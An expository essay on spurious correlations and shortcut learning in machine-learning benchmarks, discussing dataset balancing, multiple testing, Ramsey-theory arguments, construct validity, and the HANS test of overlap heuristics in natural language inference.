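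Gardner and colleagues have a good argument for balancing the words in a test of understanding, but it doesn't show that every correlation the balancing removes was spurious. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that predict the label but could be replaced without changing the label, which includes "pizza" but not "delicious".

### Why negation is hard to single out

Negation was one of the cues that first drew attention to spurious correlations in language tasks. Many people object more to a model learning that "wasn't" indicates a bad review than that "delicious" indicates a good one. "Delicious" expresses approval by itself, while "wasn't" only reverses whatever comes after it. Eisenstein observes that neither of the two tests captures this difference.

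The table shows how well each word predicts a positive review for several values of *β*₊ and *β*₋, assuming that positive and negative reviews are equally common.

| *β*₊ | *β*₋ | Positive reviews among those with "delicious" | Positive reviews among those with "wasn't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

When *β*₊ is 0.9 and *β*₋ is 0.6, people use negation more often to criticize than to praise, and both words are informative. A developer who distrusts negation could add or remove examples until *β*₊ and *β*₋ are equal, which makes "wasn't" uninformative. But the developer could just as easily make "delicious" uninformative by setting *β*₋ to 1 − *β*₊, as in the row with 0.9 and 0.1. The two words are equally suspect under the single-word criterion, and the causal test doesn't distinguish them either,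 because changing either one reverses the sentiment in every row.

Anyone who wants to remove only the correlation with negation therefore needs another reason. Eisenstein suggests looking at many tasks together and preferring that each word be directly linked to only a few labels. "Delicious" is relevant mainly to sentiment, while "not" matters in almost every language task. It would be simpler for a model to learn once what "not" does to other words than to learn a separate label for it in each task. Eisenstein offers this only as a possibility and doesn't develop it.

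Ravuru and Srivastava treat sentiment words and negation words differently. When they applied UNMASK to sentiment, it found words that strongly predicted the label in SST-2 and in IMDb reviews, then removed them from reviews while preserving the sentiment. None of the 13 features it could test had a significant effect on BERT's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since in their view sentiment words correlate with the label because these words are what the task measures. They consider negation in natural language inference a shortcut because it is "logically independent" of whether one sentence follows from another.

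The experiment gives limited support to this distinction because it used only one model and one training run. Also, an edit that removes "great" but preserves the sentiment must leave or add another sign of approval. The results show that BERT didn't depend on particular words of praise, but they don't show that it would process "great" correctly in "hardly great". The claim about logical independence is also too strong if negation can be necessary for a label, as Joshi and colleagues argue.

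## Why every finite dataset contains learnable correlations

If every correlation between a word and a label counts as a flaw, even a dataset labeled by coin flips is flawed, because some correlations arise by chance in any finite dataset. Others come from the way people collected or wrote the examples. In SNLI, the words "cat" and "sleeping" are each associated with the contradiction label. Others reflect regularities of the world or the language, such as the link between "amazing" and favorable reviews. Statistical tests can account for chance, but they can't separate the habits of SNLI's writers from facts about English.

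### False signals from chance

Suppose a developer labels each review in a collection by flipping a coin, so that no word has anything to do with the label. The developer then tests 10,000 words, each of which appears in 100 reviews. The share of positive labels among a word's 100 reviews has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so it will fall below 40% or above 60% for about 5% of the words. A test at the 5% level will therefore flag about 500 irrelevant words, half as signs of a positive review and half as signs of a negative one.

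A classifier that counted these words would beat guessing on the training reviews but be right half the time on new ones. If the developer repeated the test on a second collection, only about a dozen of the 500 words would pass again in the same direction.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each word then has to pass at the 0.0005% level, so about 73 of its 100 reviews must have the same label. This limits the chance of one or more false signals among the 10,000 words to at most 5%. Gardner and colleagues used this correction in their test of SNLI, so chance can't explain most of the correlations they found.

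More data also helps by making false signals weaker, although it doesn't reduce their number. If each word appears in 10,000 reviews, an uncorrected test at the 5% level still flags about 500 words. But the range that contains 95% of the words narrows to 49–51%, so most of the flagged words are barely better than a guess.

Rare words are a harder case, because new texts keep introducing them, and a word that appears only once predicts its label perfectly. Gardner and colleagues note that strictly ranking words by how well they predict a label would put such words at the top, so earlier researchers had to choose arbitrary cutoffs. Combinations of words add many more candidates, since 10,000 words form nearly 50 million pairs. In a related statistical problem called Freedman's paradox, variables unrelated to the outcome often look highly significant when a dataset has about as many variables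 as data points, as *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010) recounts.

### What more data cannot remove

A correlation that comes from how the data was collected will survive both remedies. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer biased words in a random 24% of SNLI than in the full dataset. The writers' habits were the same in both, and the count fell only because the test had fewer examples from which to detect bias.

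*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts in robot training data to researchers combining many smaller datasets, each with little variety and little overlap with the others. If one laboratory films from the left as robots open drawers, and another films from the right as robots stack blocks, the camera angle will predict the task no matter how many films they add. Such a cue may also be hard to see, like the traces of JPEG compression that *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines.

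A real-world regularity also persists as more data is added. Both "cat" and "favorite" predict a label in SNLI. Only "favorite" does so because of what photographs don't show, but a test can't reveal this difference.

### The Ramsey argument

Calude and Longo (2016) argue in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* that a large enough database must contain regularities even if its contents are random. They rely on Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a structure must be before a given pattern has to appear in it. They were replying to the magazine editor Chris Anderson, who wrote in 2008 that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves".

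The standard example is a party with six guests, where any two guests are either acquaintances or strangers. There will always be three guests who all know one another or three who are all strangers. This is because each guest must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three of them. If a guest knows three others and any two of those three know each other, those two and the guest are all acquainted. If no two of the three know each other, the three are all strangers. The same argument works with acquaintances and strangers swapped if the guest is a stranger to three others.

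Similarly, all 512 strings of nine 0s and 1s contain three equally spaced digits that are the same. The eight-digit string 01100110 does not, but adding a 0 to the end creates this pattern at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 creates it at positions 3, 6 and 9.

The finite Ramsey theorem generalizes the party example. Suppose every group of *n* elements in a set is sorted into one of *c* classes. For any whole numbers *b*, *n* and *c*, there is a number *γ* such that if the set has more than *γ* elements, some *b* of them have all their groups of *n* in the same class, however the groups were sorted. At the party, *b* = 3, *n* = 2, *c* = 2 and *γ* = 5. Calude and Longo let the classes stand for any criterion of correlation an analyst might choose. The theorem holds for every large enough set, including one generated by coin tosses.

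The theorem is true, but it guarantees very little that a classifier could use. *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), which restates the argument informally, calls the required size "huge". Suppose we sort all pairs of examples in a dataset of a million into two classes. Standard bounds guarantee a group of 12 examples whose pairs all fall in one class, but also show that a group of 40 need not exist. A group of 12 in a million examples does not help predict labels.

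The guaranteed pattern may also be unusable as a cue, because a cue must be a property that a model can detect in a new input and that goes with the label in many examples. The theorem might guarantee only that some evenly spaced reviews in a file have the same label, which doesn't help classify the next review. A learner finds false cues in random data mainly because it can try so many features, as with the 10,000 words, and this happens in datasets far smaller than Ramsey theory requires for long patterns.

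Calude and Longo also argue that most correlations are spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they show that almost all long strings are random in the sense that no program can compress them much. This result gives every possible string equal weight, much as the no-free-lunch theorems do for labelings. But a file of film reviews is not a typical string, since ordinary compression software can shrink English text to less than half its size, so their result doesn't show that most correlations in the reviews are spurious. They are still right that finding a pattern in a large database is not enough to justify relying on it, and the problem of multiple testing is enough to show this.

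*Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Pawliuk and Waddell, 2019) proposes treating a pattern as potentially meaningful only if it occurs more often than the guaranteed minimum. If we color every pair of items in a large dataset red or blue, at least about 25% of triangles must have all three sides the same color. Coloring the pairs by fair coin flips also gives about 25%. But if each pair has an 80% chance of being red, the expected share is 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%. Chance alone can therefore put a dataset far above the minimum. Pawliuk and Waddell also compare their data with random graphs.

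Strong correlations between unrelated quantities are most common when both follow a simple pattern, such as a steady rise. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) bounds the chance of a strong correlation between two independent sequences without simple patterns, and the bound falls exponentially with their length. Words in a shuffled dataset usually follow no such pattern, so a strong correlation between a common word and the label is unlikely to be a coincidence.

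### Balancing words, then pairs, then everything

Developers often try to remove the correlations that chance can't explain by balancing the data. VQA v2, a dataset of questions about images, pairs each image with another that has a different answer to the same question. Other developers use *adversarial filtering*, which discards the examples that a model solves easily. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing can't remove every spurious correlation without also removing what a model is supposed to learn.

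They begin with a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears equally often with each label, so the set meets the single-word criterion. But a model can get all four phrases right by memorizing the word pairs. It would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it would have to guess the sentiment of "good" alone. Negation or sarcasm can reverse longer phrases too. So if a word's correlation with a label is spurious because some context can reverse it, every phrase's correlation is also spurious.

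The next example is the exclusive-or function again, this time with the digits 0 and 1:

| Input | Original label | Label in the added example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original examples are already balanced for single digits. Balancing the pairs means adding each input again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. The same happens with text. If the longest document has *n* words, balancing every combination of up to *n* words requires every complete document to appear equally often with each label.

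No sensible developer would balance "very good" by labeling it negative half the time, since those labels would be wrong. A developer could instead add "not very good" with a negative label. Schwartz and Stanovsky exclude this option by assuming that balancing is the last step and that developers can't add longer texts. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove all the spurious correlations while keeping enough signal.

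A dataset can balance single words and pairs and still leave something to learn. If the label is 1 whenever an odd number of three binary digits are 1, and all eight inputs are equally common, only the three digits together predict the label. But a longer context might also reverse what a combination of three words predicts, so by the same reasoning that correlation would be spurious. The argument therefore defeats the principle that a correlation is spurious whenever some context could reverse it. Balancing may still be useful, and Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that removing some spurious correlations can improve generalization. Gardner and colleagues avoid the regress only by limiting their claim to single words.

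Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race between datasets and models. They suggest that larger models learn subtler correlations, which leads developers to filter more aggressively. On HellaSWAG, a filtered dataset about everyday situations, the first models tested scored 47%, and later ones reached 93%. These scores are weak evidence that the later models learned subtler correlations, because the scores would also have risen if the models had become better at the task.

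*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) points out that balancing methods often require developers to know exactly which shift to counteract, which is unrealistic when there may be many spurious correlations. Balancing a known shortcut can even make the intended rule harder to learn. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to decide whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest was odd or even.

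| Training examples where the shortcut works | One layer, one attention head: runs that learned the sum rule | Two layers, two attention heads: runs that learned the sum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The larger network never learned the sum rule at 50%, even though the shortcut carries no information there. Chou and Hoang suggest that a network which quickly learns the shortcut has little left to learn from the examples that fit it, so the exceptions dominate further training. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. They counted a run as a success if it got every test example right at any checkpoint, even if it later got worse. Because the result comes from tiny networks and lists of numbers, it is a reason to check the effects of balancing rather than to avoid balancing.

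### Defaults that readers need

Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that balancing would remove some correlations that models should learn. When they wrote in 2022, the sensible answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden. In a text about 2019 it was Donald Trump, and in a conversation about the first season of *The West Wing* it was the fictional Josiah Bartlet. People seldom specify the year or the world they are talking about, so a reader needs a default. Common sense also relies on defaults. We assume that someone who receives a gift is pleased, although some gifts are disappointing.

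Context should arguably override a default, and balanced data might train a model to use it. For example, a dataset could make the president's name uninformative by itself but keep the link between the name and the year. Schwartz and Stanovsky recognize this possibility but answer that much of the context is usually missing. They also concede that defaults can mislead. Many people think Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because a country's largest city is often its capital. Defaults also go out of date, as the one about the president has since 2022.

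Sometimes a model's best response is to give no answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for sentiment the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for finding influential words each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the top three. This is a single example, and they don't claim it shows how common the problem is. They propose letting models abstain or ask the user for more information, since guessing carries no penalty for a model that must always choose a label.

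This proposal is compatible with their defense of defaults if the decision to answer depends on how reliable the default is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and abstaining earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 90%. A model could reasonably answer the question about the president and ask about the film. But telling the two cases apart requires an estimate of how often each default is right, and a model can't learn this from data in which every default is right no more often than chance.

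Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender. They want to discourage models from using these links as defaults, even when they are common in text, because they can do harm. This ethical reason would not show up in a table of word counts.

Finding that a word predicts the label in a benchmark doesn't show that the benchmark is faulty. If no word or combination of words predicted the label, a model couldn't work out the answers from the text. To show a fault, a critic has to rule out chance and then explain why a model that uses the correlation is not doing what the benchmark is supposed to test.

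## The view that the intended construct decides

Psychologists use *construct* to mean the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure. On the construct view, a cue is a shortcut if a model can use it to score well without having that ability. The same word or patch of pixels can then be a shortcut in one test and good evidence in another, even if both tests use the same inputs and labels.

### Construct validity

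The idea comes from a time when psychologists were unsure how to check tests of qualities such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, contrast these tests with simpler ones. An employer who asks applicants to arrange blocks only to predict their job performance can later compare the scores with that performance. For anxiety, there is no later event that everyone accepts as the true measure. A test of anxiety has *construct validity* to the extent that differences in anxiety explain the differences in scores.

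Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone who only wants to predict sweating can stop there. Someone who claims the test measures anxiety has to address rival explanations, such as academic ambition. If the test measured ambition, a threat to the students' money should produce a different result, and the scores should also be related to career goals. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that links a construct to other constructs and to observable facts its *nomological network*. Researchers test the claim about anxiety by checking the network's predictions.

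Researchers can sometimes estimate how much of a score reflects something other than the intended construct. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant. If the creativity test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 0.60², or 36%. The relevant share is then between 36% and 84%.

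Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two ways a test can fail to measure its construct. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something other than the construct affects the scores. This can make a test too hard, as when the English in a history exam is so difficult that poor readers who know the history fail. It can also make a test too easy, as when some students already know the passage in a reading test, or when a clue in the format gives away the answer to anyone skilled at taking tests.

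A shortcut makes a test too easy in this way. If we want to know whether a network can recognize a collapsed lung, the chest tube gives away the answer. But if a hospital only wants to count the past cases in its archive, the tube is good evidence. Messick similarly treats difficult English as a legitimate part of a test whose only purpose is to predict performance in a job that requires reading.

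Messick calls deciding what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". The ability to explain mathematical ideas, for instance, may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge. But the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics set standards for a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes communication. A student who knows the mathematics but explains it badly would deserve a high score on a test of mathematical knowledge and a lower score on a test of mathematical power.

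### "Amazing" and the proud angler

Gardner and colleagues likewise consider "amazing" a useful cue for classifying film reviews, but they call it a "red herring" if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

On the construct view, we should expect this concession. The two cases can have identical reviews and labels and differ only in the claim based on the score. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A high score is stronger evidence that a model can sort reviews like these than that it understands them.

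Both of Messick's problems can occur in such a dataset. If nearly every "amazing" is praise, a model can score well without working out how the word is used. The dataset then also underrepresents the construct, because too few reviews negate the word or use it sarcastically. Adding such reviews would help with both. A developer who only wanted to know whether a model had learned the meaning of "amazing" would have no reason to add them, since the usual link between the word and praise is part of that meaning.

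Bell and Wang give an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each photograph has one of 1,000 labels, which include "tench" (a freshwater fish), "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person". One photograph labeled "tench" shows a person posing proudly with a tench they caught. The dataset also has no label for the person's pride or the occasion.

If many photographs of tench show an angler holding the fish, hands and fishing clothes will predict the label. A network that relies on them is taking a shortcut if we are testing whether it can identify the species. For someone sorting a family album, the angler is the subject of the picture and the species hardly matters. Whether these cues count as a shortcut therefore depends on the task, but the answer isn't arbitrary. Once we decide to test species recognition, we can check for it by showing the network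 a photograph of the same angler with a different fish.

### What follows from a sentence

The choice of construct can also change the labels. In 2005, Ido Dagan and colleagues launched a series of public challenges called Recognizing Textual Entailment, an early form of natural language inference. By their definition, a text entails a second sentence, the *hypothesis*, if someone reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces the guidelines, under which annotators accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. Annotators could also rely on common knowledge, such as that a country's president is one of its citizens.

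The linguists Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected in the same year that the definition was too loose. They wanted clearer limits on the use of world knowledge and a distinction between what a sentence entails and what it merely suggests. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to annotators without special training. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) reports that he thought the right standard was "what a human would be happy to infer from a piece of text".

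A pair of sentences from Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, shows what depends on this choice:

- **Text:** Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived.
- **Hypothesis:** Some of the passengers died in the crash.

The hypothesis doesn't strictly follow, because "most survived" would still be true if everyone had survived. But a reader will normally conclude that some passengers died, since a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have said so.

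| What the test should measure | Correct label | Treating "most" as a sign of "not all" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict entailment | Neutral | A shortcut, if the dataset rewards it |
| What a typical reader would conclude | Entailment | Part of the ability |

A dataset could reward the shortcut if ordinary readers labeled it and a developer then presented the scores as a measure of strict logic. A model that had learned what "most" usually suggests would get this pair right without using logic, while one that reasoned strictly would answer "neutral" and be marked wrong.

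Korman and colleagues prefer the reader-based approach but show that it needs limits. Someone who reads "All your base are belong to us" will naturally infer that the author is not a native speaker of English. The bad grammar is a good cue, and people do use it, but the author's native language is not part of the sentence's content. Korman and colleagues therefore ask whether a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring the content of the hypothesis from the content of the text. This definition rules out the inference from grammar. It also depends on what readers have good reason to infer rather than what they do infer, so a survey of readers can't fully settle whether an inference meets it.

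*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls labels based on annotators' judgments "entailment by democracy" and accepts them for studying how entailment works in everyday language. Such labels would be a poor choice for testing whether a model can check a proof. Collecting more of them wouldn't resolve the dispute, because the two sides want to measure different abilities.

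### How benchmark developers define what they measure

A developer can avoid some of this confusion by stating the construct before writing the questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often developers do so. The review started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and automatic screening by a language model reduced these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected and coded 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models.

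| What the paper provided | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers considered the definition contested in 47.8% of the papers that had one, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. These figures depend partly on judgment. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. But if the figures are roughly right, many disputes about shortcuts concern benchmarks whose developers never settled which cues a model was allowed to use.

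Bean and colleagues recommend that developers define the target precisely, state what they are leaving out, and measure distinct components separately. If people disagree about the definition, a developer can still rule out some shortcuts in advance, for example by stating that repeating a memorized answer is not reasoning.

Bean and colleagues also recommend that a benchmark measure only what it is meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, such as a particular computer notation, and a model may get the format wrong even if it has solved the problem. A developer could test formatting separately or let the model try again. If a reasoning test depends on knowledge of the world, the developer could test that knowledge first and adjust the scores.

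Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Its developers wanted to measure reasoning and noted that the problems also required arithmetic, so they gave their model a calculator. They said the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have liked them to measure how much each contributed, since a low score might reflect either one. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they want greater clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

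*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes to check constructs statistically. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (*convergent validity*). The pattern should also distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities (*discriminant validity*). The paper starts from a latent factor model, which in its simplest form is

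score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*c*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *c*ᵢ is the model's unobserved capability, *a*ⱼ reflects how easy the benchmark is, *b*ⱼ is how strongly its scores depend on the capability, and *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else. This makes a claim about a construct testable, because benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing may turn out only weakly related.

However, the statistics alone can't show what the shared factor is. If the same shortcut works on every mathematics benchmark, models that use it will do well on all of them, and *c*ᵢ will partly measure how good a model is at using the shortcut. To detect this, a developer would need a benchmark on which the shortcut fails.

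### Cues that are valid but unfair

People sometimes object to a cue because using it causes harm. Bell and Wang mention an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked women's résumés lower because it was trained on résumés mostly from men. If the tool was supposed to find people who would do the job well, gender was irrelevant to the construct and the scores were invalid. But if its purpose had been to predict whom the company would hire, and managers would keep favoring men, gender would be a valid cue, though rejecting an applicant because of it would still be unfair.

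Bell and Wang also consider a program that generates pictures. When asked for a nurse, it may produce mostly women in hospitals, and when asked for a CEO, mostly men in boardrooms. The objection is that such pictures reinforce stereotypes, not that the program has learned a quirk of its training data, since most nurses are women and most CEOs of large American companies are men. Whether this is a good objection depends on whether the pictures should reflect the world as it is or as it could be, which we can't determine by testing the program's accuracy.

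Researchers judge harm by different standards. Some object only to correlations that do damage, while others object to any use of a sensitive attribute, so they can disagree about the same cue. In CelebA, the dataset of celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used for their hair-color task, 95% of the people with blond hair are women. Researchers treat gender as a spurious cue there because it is a sensitive attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that a wrong guess about hair color does much harm.

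Messick holds that bad consequences count against a test's validity only if they come from a flaw in what the test measures. Suppose one group of students gets low scores on a science test and loses university places as a result. If the scores are low because the test used needlessly difficult English, the test is invalid for those students, and a better test would help them. If the scores are low because the students went to worse schools and learned less science, the test may be accurate. The lost places are then a problem of social policy that a more accurate test won't solve.

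The distinction also affects what developers have to justify. Removing an irrelevant cue makes a score a better measure of the construct, but removing a valid one can make predictions less accurate, and developers then have to argue that the gain in fairness justifies the lost accuracy. The same question can arise for a patient's race, which networks can detect in medical images. Messick also discusses the reverse case, in which testers adjust scores to help minority groups. He says that these adjustments distort what the score means, whatever their social purpose, and that psychologists should keep them separate from valid measurement.

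Not everyone in educational testing accepts such a clean separation. Messick includes social consequences in his broad concept of validity, and arranges its parts in a table with evidence and consequences along one side and test interpretation and use along the other. Shepard (2016) calls the table a mistake because it separates aspects of validity that belong together, and wants researchers to evaluate a test for each particular use. One could then argue that a hiring test that is unfair to applicants is not valid for hiring. It still helps to say whether the score is inaccurate or the decision is unjust, because a developer can fix inaccuracy with better data but may not be able to fix injustice that way.

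### Vague constructs and moving goalposts

One objection to the construct view is that researchers don't agree on what "reasoning" or "understanding" means. A critic who calls a cue irrelevant to such a construct may therefore be expressing little more than dislike of the cue. Cronbach and Meehl partly accept this objection. They write that we will be able to say what anxiety is only when we know all the laws that involve it, and that the concept remains somewhat vague until then.

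They reply that a vague construct can still have testable consequences. We don't need a complete theory of anxiety to reject a test of it whose scores depend on academic ambition, and people who disagree about what reasoning is can agree that a student who has seen the answer key hasn't shown any reasoning. This reply works for clear cases such as the metal token on an X-ray, but not when the disagreement is about the cue itself. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean openly attacking people, while another also counts hidden hostility. The evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. They have to state their definitions before anyone can validate the test for both of them, and so do the two sides in the dispute about entailment.

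Another objection is that people can change the construct when they don't like the result. When a model does well on a test of understanding, a critic can say that the test never measured understanding. A developer whose model turns out to rely on the word "amazing" can defend it by saying that the benchmark was only meant to test the classification of film reviews.

Changing a construct is sometimes right. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. But thermometers gave more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points for a given material, and physicists later developed a theory that explained why. We now trust the thermometer when it disagrees with our hands. Cronbach and Meehl therefore allow researchers to revise a construct after a surprising result, but they treat the revision as a new definition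 that must be tested on new data. Otherwise the researchers may just have fitted the theory to the results they already had.

This rule applies to both critics and developers. A critic who says that a model succeeded through a shortcut should name the cue and predict which new questions the model will get wrong. Researchers suspected, for example, that models had seen the GSM8K problems during training. When they tested models on similar new problems, the scores fell significantly, and Bean and colleagues think earlier exposure was the likely cause. If the scores had held up, the critics would have had to withdraw the charge or make a different prediction. A determined critic can still keep redefining reasoning, but the rule requires a test that each new definition could fail.

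Another difficulty in applying the construct view to machines is that Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute of people, and the evidence that validates a test for people may not carry over to a model. A teacher can usually assume that a pupil who solves long word problems can also add, so the teacher can learn a lot from a few such problems. GSM8K's developers couldn't assume this about their model, so they gave it a calculator. A high score on an exam written for people is therefore weaker evidence about a model until someone has checked that a model with the tested abilities also has the ones that examiners take for granted in people.

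## Word overlap and negation in natural language inference

In natural language inference, the first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. A hypothesis that only repeats words from the premise often follows from it, and one that contains "not" often contradicts it. Nobody could do the task while ignoring which words the sentences share or whether one of them is negated, yet researchers regularly call both cues spurious.

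Word overlap is linked to entailment because shortening a true sentence usually leaves a true sentence. For example, "Tourists helped the lawyer" follows from "Angry tourists helped the lawyer". Negation is linked to contradiction because adding "not" to a hypothesis that follows from the premise usually produces one that the premise rules out.

### How writers strengthen the link

The way people wrote the main datasets makes both cues more reliable. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggest that crowdworkers often wrote a true hypothesis by deleting words from the premise and a false one by inserting a negation. One worker, given a picture caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

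In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Since the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis containing only premise words is entailed about 96% of the time. Negation and other telltale words also let a simple classifier choose the right label from the hypothesis alone for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI. Always guessing the most common label would be right about 35% of the time. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) describes a 2018 study by Adam Poliak and colleagues, in which models that saw only the hypothesis did better than guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

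Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found that physicians, like crowdworkers, used explicit negation to write contradictions. The physicians also wrote contradictions by asserting that the patient was in good health. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artifacts in datasets written by language models.

The resulting datasets contain few examples that would correct a model's mistake. In one MNLI training set of 206,175 pairs, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts only 1,521 in which the hypothesis follows despite containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts don't make any individual example wrong. The problem is how often a word appears with each label, and deleting examples can create a new imbalance. If a developer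 removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test of whether models treat word overlap as proof of entailment. HANS targets three rules a model might learn. For each rule, the table gives a case where it fails and the numbers of MNLI training examples that support and contradict it.

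| The model assumes that a premise entails | Premise and hypothesis where this fails | MNLI examples for | MNLI examples against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made from its words (*lexical overlap*) | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Any unbroken string of its words (*subsequence*) | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
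| Any complete phrase or clause in it (*constituent*) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so examples counted for a narrower rule are also counted for the broader ones. The broadest rule is right in 89% of the MNLI examples where it applies. A model may not learn much from the 261 exceptions, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the overlap rule and add another for missing negations, which would leave 128 exceptions in a training set of 392,702 pairs.

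For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the hypothesis follows and five in which it doesn't. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each grammatical pattern a template requires. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear.

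They trained four models of the time on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, SPINN uses a parse tree, and BERT had been pretrained on a large body of text. These are their accuracies in 2019:

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent | HANS, not entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% / 100% / 97% | 1% / 2% / 3% |
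| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 100% / 99% | 1% / 2% / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 96% / 93% | 2% / 6% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 99% / 98% | 16% / 4% / 16% |

Random guessing would score 50% in every HANS column. These models answered "entailment" almost every time, so difficulty alone can't explain their scores. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors were split about evenly between the two labels.

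BERT's accuracy varied with the construction. It correctly classified 39% of the non-entailed pairs with a conjunction, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but none of the pairs that only swap subject and object. Other research had shown that BERT can choose a verb form that agrees with its subject, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think that BERT probably had the grammatical information, but that little in MNLI trained it to use that information for inference.

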